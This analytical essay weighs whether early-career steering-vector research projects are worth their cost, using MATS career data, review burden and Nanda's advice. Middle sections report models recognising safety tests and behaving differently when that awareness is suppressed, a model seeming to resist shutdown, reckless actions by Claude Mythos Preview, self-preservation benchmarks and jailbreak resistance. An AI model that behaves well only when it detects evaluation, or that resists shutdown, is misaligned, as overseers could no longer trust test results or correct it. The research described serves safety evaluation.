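A steering project can be worth doing even if its result is wrong, because the newcomer who does it may learn to do better research. But it also takes time from mentors, reviewers and readers, and the newcomer could have worked on something else. There is some evidence on both sides, but most of it concerns interpretability or AI safety in general, and very little is about steering alone.

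### Careers after a fellowship

In August 2025 Nanda reported that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers and 15 papers at top conferences. Seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Five of the eight scholars in a recent cohort had started with minimal interpretability experience.

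Nanda gave these figures himself while recruiting for his next cohort, and they cover only his own scholars. He is a well-known mentor who chooses scholars largely by how they do in a trial research project, so many of them might have succeeded anyway. One of the seven works for him at Google DeepMind. The papers cover interpretability as a whole, and he doesn't say how many involved steering.

Figures for the whole programme are also impressive but have similar problems. In its call for summer 2026 applications, MATS reported 446 fellows over four years and more than 150 papers, with about 80% of alumni working in AI safety or security. In another notice, MATS gives the 80% figure only for people who graduated before 2025. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, for about 120 offers. People who get through that selection would probably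 have had good careers without the programme.

The same analysis reports a 2025 alumni survey. Among the 106 respondents in its table, about 64% had published something since taking part, and a third had a paper at a top conference. These rates are probably higher than the rates for all alumni, because answering was voluntary and successful people are more likely to reply. The column for jobs at leading AI companies looks wrong, since it lists all 18 respondents from the latest cohort as having such jobs.

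In the survey, alumni also reported what MATS had done for them. They mentioned improved skills most often (32 times), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). Together, credentials and contacts were mentioned more than twice as often as skills.

A 2024 MATS survey came closest to showing what would have happened without the programme. In it, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Only 8% thought it had made their publication much better. These answers are alumni's own guesses, but they suggest a smaller effect than the employment figures do.

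Employers may also care less about a steering paper than newcomers expect. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations lack senior people to supervise juniors, so they look for candidates who need little supervision. They trust publications less than direct experience of working with someone or a strong reference from a colleague they know. Some interviewees said a three-month project is too short to show whether a fellow can work independently.

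Nanda's advice that public research is the best credential still makes sense for people outside these programmes, who have no well-known mentor to recommend them. Nanda considers most other mentored programmes weaker than MATS, though often worth applying to, so the MATS figures are a poor guide to outcomes after less supervised projects.

### From prompt pairs to tests of Claude

Steering has found a practical use in safety testing, where researchers try to stop a model from recognising that it is in a test.

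Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a steering experiment on 100 honeypots, invented situations in which the model could do something unethical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of cases it remarked that the situation looked like a test. The researchers collected 14 vectors related to being tested or to fiction and subtracted them, one at a time, while the model answered. Ten of the vectors were SAE features, and the other four each came from a pair of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and the second described an AI having a conversation with a user.

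Every vector made Claude Sonnet 4.5 talk less about testing. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8 or 9% of cases. Ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones reduced talk of testing by a smaller amount and caused no misbehaviour. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of these situations without steering. Anthropic concludes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but that it has also improved. The effect of steering varied between tests. It led to one or a few bad actions in 50 situations about sabotaging research, and to none in a test about financial crime.

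The evidence is a little weaker for the four prompt-pair vectors than for the SAE features. Anthropic didn't scale these vectors to a standard length, so the random features, which matched the SAE features, weren't an exact control for them. Anthropic also tuned the steering strengths by trial and error and wants better methods for choosing them.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of direction, Nanda treats this as a model of useful research. He gives prompt-pair vectors too much credit when he says that what worked was subtracting the difference in activations on a single pair of prompts, and that the ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models had contributed nothing. When the researchers repeated the experiment in longer automated audits, two vectors stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour. One came from a pair of prompts about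 fictional and real scenarios, and the other was an SAE feature for fake or suspicious content.

The four vectors use nearly the same method as activation addition, which Turner and colleagues had tried on GPT-2-XL two years earlier. This suggests that the small-model work influenced them but doesn't prove it, since subtracting one set of activations from another is simple enough for a company's researchers to think of independently.

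A MATS fellowship project was pursuing the same idea at about the same time. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua summarised Anthropic's results and mentioned the MATS work, which used models trained to act differently when someone is evaluating them. Two later papers clearly build on what Hua and colleagues published. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) rebuilds their probes in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and steers with the CAA protocol.

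The other paper, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), uses their steering to check its own benchmark. If recognising the test had been masking a model's tendency to preserve itself, suppressing that recognition should have raised its self-preservation score. For Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, the score hardly changed. Steering the model to be more aware of the test lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. The same check wasn't feasible on Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-R1.

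Anthropic has continued to steer its models in safety tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing that model's ability to recognize tests modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, with limited effects on other evaluations. The researchers also used emotion and persona vectors to investigate why Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless actions. According to *Alignment Assessment (Part 2)*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and do more damage, while vectors for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect.

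Small projects have also borrowed ideas from the companies. Jeong's work, done on one consumer graphics card, began as an attempt to find Claude's emotion vectors in open models.

### Vectors for a model's character

Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits. They have a lot in common with CAA, which had already produced vectors for traits such as sycophancy.

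Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* extends this approach from single traits to whole characters. Researchers in MATS and Anthropic's fellowship programme had three open-weight models play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the models' activations. They took the difference between the average activations for the normal Assistant character and for the others, and called this direction the Assistant Axis.

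Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt other identities, and some invented human life stories. Steering towards it reduced harmful answers in a test of 1,100 jailbreak attempts. Because constant steering might damage the models' abilities, the team also tried a gentler method that changes activations only when they move outside their normal range along the axis. This cut harmful answers by about half without lowering scores on tests of general ability.

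The axis is a difference in means, which students learn to calculate on small models, and the gentler method is a response to the kind of side effects that Stickland and colleagues measured on Llama-2-7B-chat. The project's largest model, however, has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 GB at 16 bits each, more than any of the single cards in the earlier studies can hold. Anthropic doesn't report how well a system prompt telling the model to stay in character would have worked, and it doesn't claim to use the method in Claude.

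### Cheap corrections

Low cost also made much of the criticism possible, since few outsiders could have checked the original experiments if they had needed a large cluster. Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on one graphics card. Pres, Braun and their colleagues found further problems using Llama-2-7B-chat, the same model that had made CAA popular.

At least some of these critics were early in their own research careers. Braun's experiments were part of a master's thesis, and Brumley worked in a mentored research programme. Their work shows that the same kind of short project can produce careful negative results, though two examples are too few to show that newcomers wrote most of the corrections.

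Researchers have also used steering vectors to check a more expensive method, sparse autoencoders, which Nanda's team spent most of 2024 studying. For the first half of the year, the team measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, and Nanda thinks they learned little from this. They then tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. Steering vectors and linear probes worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The autoencoders were useful when the researchers didn't know what they were looking for.

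### What the projects cost other people

The graphics card is a small part of the cost of a fellowship project. MATS pays each fellow a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks and provides up to $12,000 for compute, plus housing and travel. Nanda, a senior researcher, meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, or 18 hours over the programme. A steering vector takes minutes to make, so most of the money and effort goes on people. The organisations in the hiring interviews also said that supervision was what they lacked most.

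By a rough estimate, reviewing the steering papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 took about 2,200 hours, a little more than one person's working year. This assumes that steering papers were accepted at the same rate as the rest, about a quarter, so the 60 accepted ones came from about 240 submissions. It also assumes three reviews per submission and three hours per review. That is a lot of unpaid work, but it is only about 1% of the conference's reviewing, and the share spent on bad steering papers can't be larger than that.

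Readers may lose more time than reviewers. If a paper recommends a vector without comparing it with a prompt, everyone who considers using the vector has to run the comparison themselves or use it without knowing whether a prompt would work as well. Ten teams may each spend a day on a test that the original researcher could have run once.

### Crowded questions

Someone who chooses interpretability because it is cheap might otherwise have worked on a more neglected problem. In a podcast interview with Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, Nanda said that AI safety needs more people in all its areas, including mechanistic interpretability. But he also expected his own field to be "disproportionately oversubscribed", because it attracts curious people and has better teaching materials than newer areas, such as research on controlling untrustworthy models. He advised anyone without a strong preference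 to choose a more neglected area. The episode's written summary goes a little further and describes the field as probably too popular relative to other alignment research.

Nanda also thinks that people in AI safety worry too much about which areas are neglected. Researchers aren't interchangeable, and he believes he would be much less effective elsewhere. In the longer transcript from 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation behind the podcast, he says that many people have been drawn to interpretability because they can start without much computing power. He adds that enthusiasm for one field means effort is poorly allocated, but it also brings in people who would otherwise not work on safety at all, possibly including himself.

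The loss therefore depends on what the entrants would have done instead. If a student would have worked on a neglected safety problem, the field may lose something when they choose steering. If they would have left AI safety, the field gains even if they work on a crowded question. The application numbers don't show how many people are in each group.

*The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, criticizes alignment research in general more harshly. It opens with a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Steering fits this comparison because its tools are easy to use. The use of steering in tests of Claude partly answers the criticism, because the easy tool helped with a pressing problem that companies had.

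Nanda has also warned newcomers about fads, which he describes as topics that are popular for a year or so and then run into their limits. Someone catching up on older papers may not notice that the field has moved on. He didn't call steering a fad, and his main example in September 2025 was the many papers that made small improvements to sparse autoencoders or simply applied them to a new task, including some of his own.

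Part of Nanda's warning about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also applies to steering. He says that "what if we used SAEs for X?" isn't a good enough reason for a research project. Neither is the fact that nobody has yet steered a particular trait in a particular model. But a weak steering project wastes fewer resources than a weak SAE project, because SAEs take a lot of compute to train.

Newcomers also have other inexpensive projects to choose from. In the conversation with Wiblin, Nanda describes his team's investigation of a model that seemed to resist being shut down. A team member read the model's written reasoning and found that it was only trying to finish a set of maths problems and was confused about what the user wanted. The resistance disappeared when the model was told in the prompt that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. The investigation required no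 access to activations, and Nanda points out that anyone could do similar work on an open reasoning model.

### Work that changes nothing in practice

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability researchers should judge their work by the decisions it makes possible. They report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 ICML workshop on this theme had at least one reviewer who described the work as insufficiently actionable.

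21.8% of papers received the complaint from at least one reviewer, which doesn't mean that reviewers agreed those papers were useless. If each paper had three reviewers who decided independently, each reviewer would need to make the complaint about only 8% of papers to produce that share. Reviewers at a workshop on actionability were also more likely than usual to raise the issue. But authors who submitted to such a workshop presumably thought their work was practical, so the share might be higher elsewhere.

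The figure covers interpretability as a whole and may not apply to steering. Orgad and colleagues call research actionable if it guides decisions outside interpretability, and they include steering among their successful examples because it directly changes what a model does. A steering paper usually proposes a clear action, but readers may doubt whether it is worth taking. Their checklist covers whether a method beats prompting and fine-tuning, works in different settings and leaves other abilities intact, and many steering papers don't report these results.

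Nanda suspects that interpretability has more to offer for understanding models than for steering them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says there are many ways to change a model's behaviour but few ways to understand what is happening inside it. He gives the example of a probe that detects someone using a model to develop biological weapons. A company could respond by subtracting the direction for biological weapons and hoping that this works, but he would rather turn the model off.

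His team now tries to start from a practical goal, such as stopping a model from thinking it is being tested, and then picks a task that can show whether a method makes progress towards it. The researchers still follow their curiosity, but Nanda wants them to stop after about two weeks and look for an objective test of their findings. This standard is demanding for a beginner, but a small steering project can meet it. Someone who wants to make a model less sycophantic could decide at the start which conversations to test and how much better than a prompt the vector must perform.

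### Practice projects and publications

The best defence of these projects is that they can be good practice without being original. Nanda tells beginners to ignore novelty at first and to spend at least an hour after each small project working out what went wrong. A student who repeats CAA on a new model can learn to save activations, find bugs and design controls, even if the result is already known. Steering suits this kind of practice because a failed attempt takes little time and compute.

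This justifies doing the project but not necessarily publishing it. Once a student publishes a result, other people spend time reading it and may build on it. Supervision doesn't remove the risk that the result is wrong. Nanda has written that he is sure at least one paper he co-authored in the past year or two is substantially false.

A student deciding whether to publish could ask what someone who already knows the main re-tests would learn from the result. That reader would learn very little if the paper only shows that a vector makes one more small model choose more sycophantic answers in multiple choice. A paper that reports the effect on every input across several sizes of a recent model, and compares it with a good prompt, would be informative even if the vector fails. The project can also be a plain replication. Nanda considers deliberate attempts to reproduce or challenge earlier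 work completely reasonable, as long as the researcher knows that the work is a repeat.

Setting the bar for publication too high can hide failed experiments. Suppose 20 students each try to steer a different behaviour, and five succeed. If only those five publish, the method will appear to work every time. A shared table of all 20 results would be quicker to read than five papers and would show the correct success rate of 25%. For ordinary practice projects, a short post with code and a complete list of results is probably better than writing a paper or publishing nothing.

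Publishing an incomplete explanation can also help if others can correct it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda recalls supervising a paper that presented evidence for his hypothesis about how tiny neural networks perform a mathematical operation. A second paper found that the hypothesis was partly right but missed important things. A third reached the same conclusion about both earlier papers and gave a more rigorous account. Because the networks were tiny, checking the explanations took few resources.

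Hiring practices could reduce the pressure to publish too early. Some people MATS interviewed want mentors to write a structured evaluation of each fellow, covering research judgement, speed, communication and independence. A fellow could then get credit for noticing that a project had failed. People without a mentor would still need public work to show what they can do.

The skills worth practising may also be changing. The same interviewees expect less demand for junior technical work within two to five years as AI systems take over more of it, and more demand for people who can choose good questions and check what the systems produce. A student may therefore learn little by having a coding assistant run the standard steering experiment, and could learn more by predicting the result first and then looking for reasons to doubt it.

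### The missing comparison

No study compares people who began with a steering project to similar people who began with something else. The MATS figures combine the effects of talent, money, mentorship and reputation, and do not isolate the effect of topic choice. Braun and Brumley did useful work on steering, but nobody knows what they would have done without it, or how many others tried a steering project and then left the field.

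MATS has some of the data such a study would need. It scored applicants to its summer 2026 programme on research skills, technical ability and soft skills, so it could compare fellows with similar scores who worked on different topics. The comparison would need to include fellows who published nothing, because looking only at published authors would miss failed projects. MATS could then check who was still doing research two or three years later, and ask independent reviewers to rate that research without knowing which topic each fellow had started on.

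One programme may be too small to detect a difference in how many people stay in the field. If 80% of one group and 70% of the other stayed, a study would need about 290 people in each group to detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, which is more than all the fellows MATS has had. Detecting a difference of 20 percentage points would take about 80 people in each group, which several programmes could manage by pooling their records. Even then, because fellows choose their topics, some of the difference could come from the kind of person who picks steering. Randomly assigning the first practice project, which lasts only a few days, would largely solve this.
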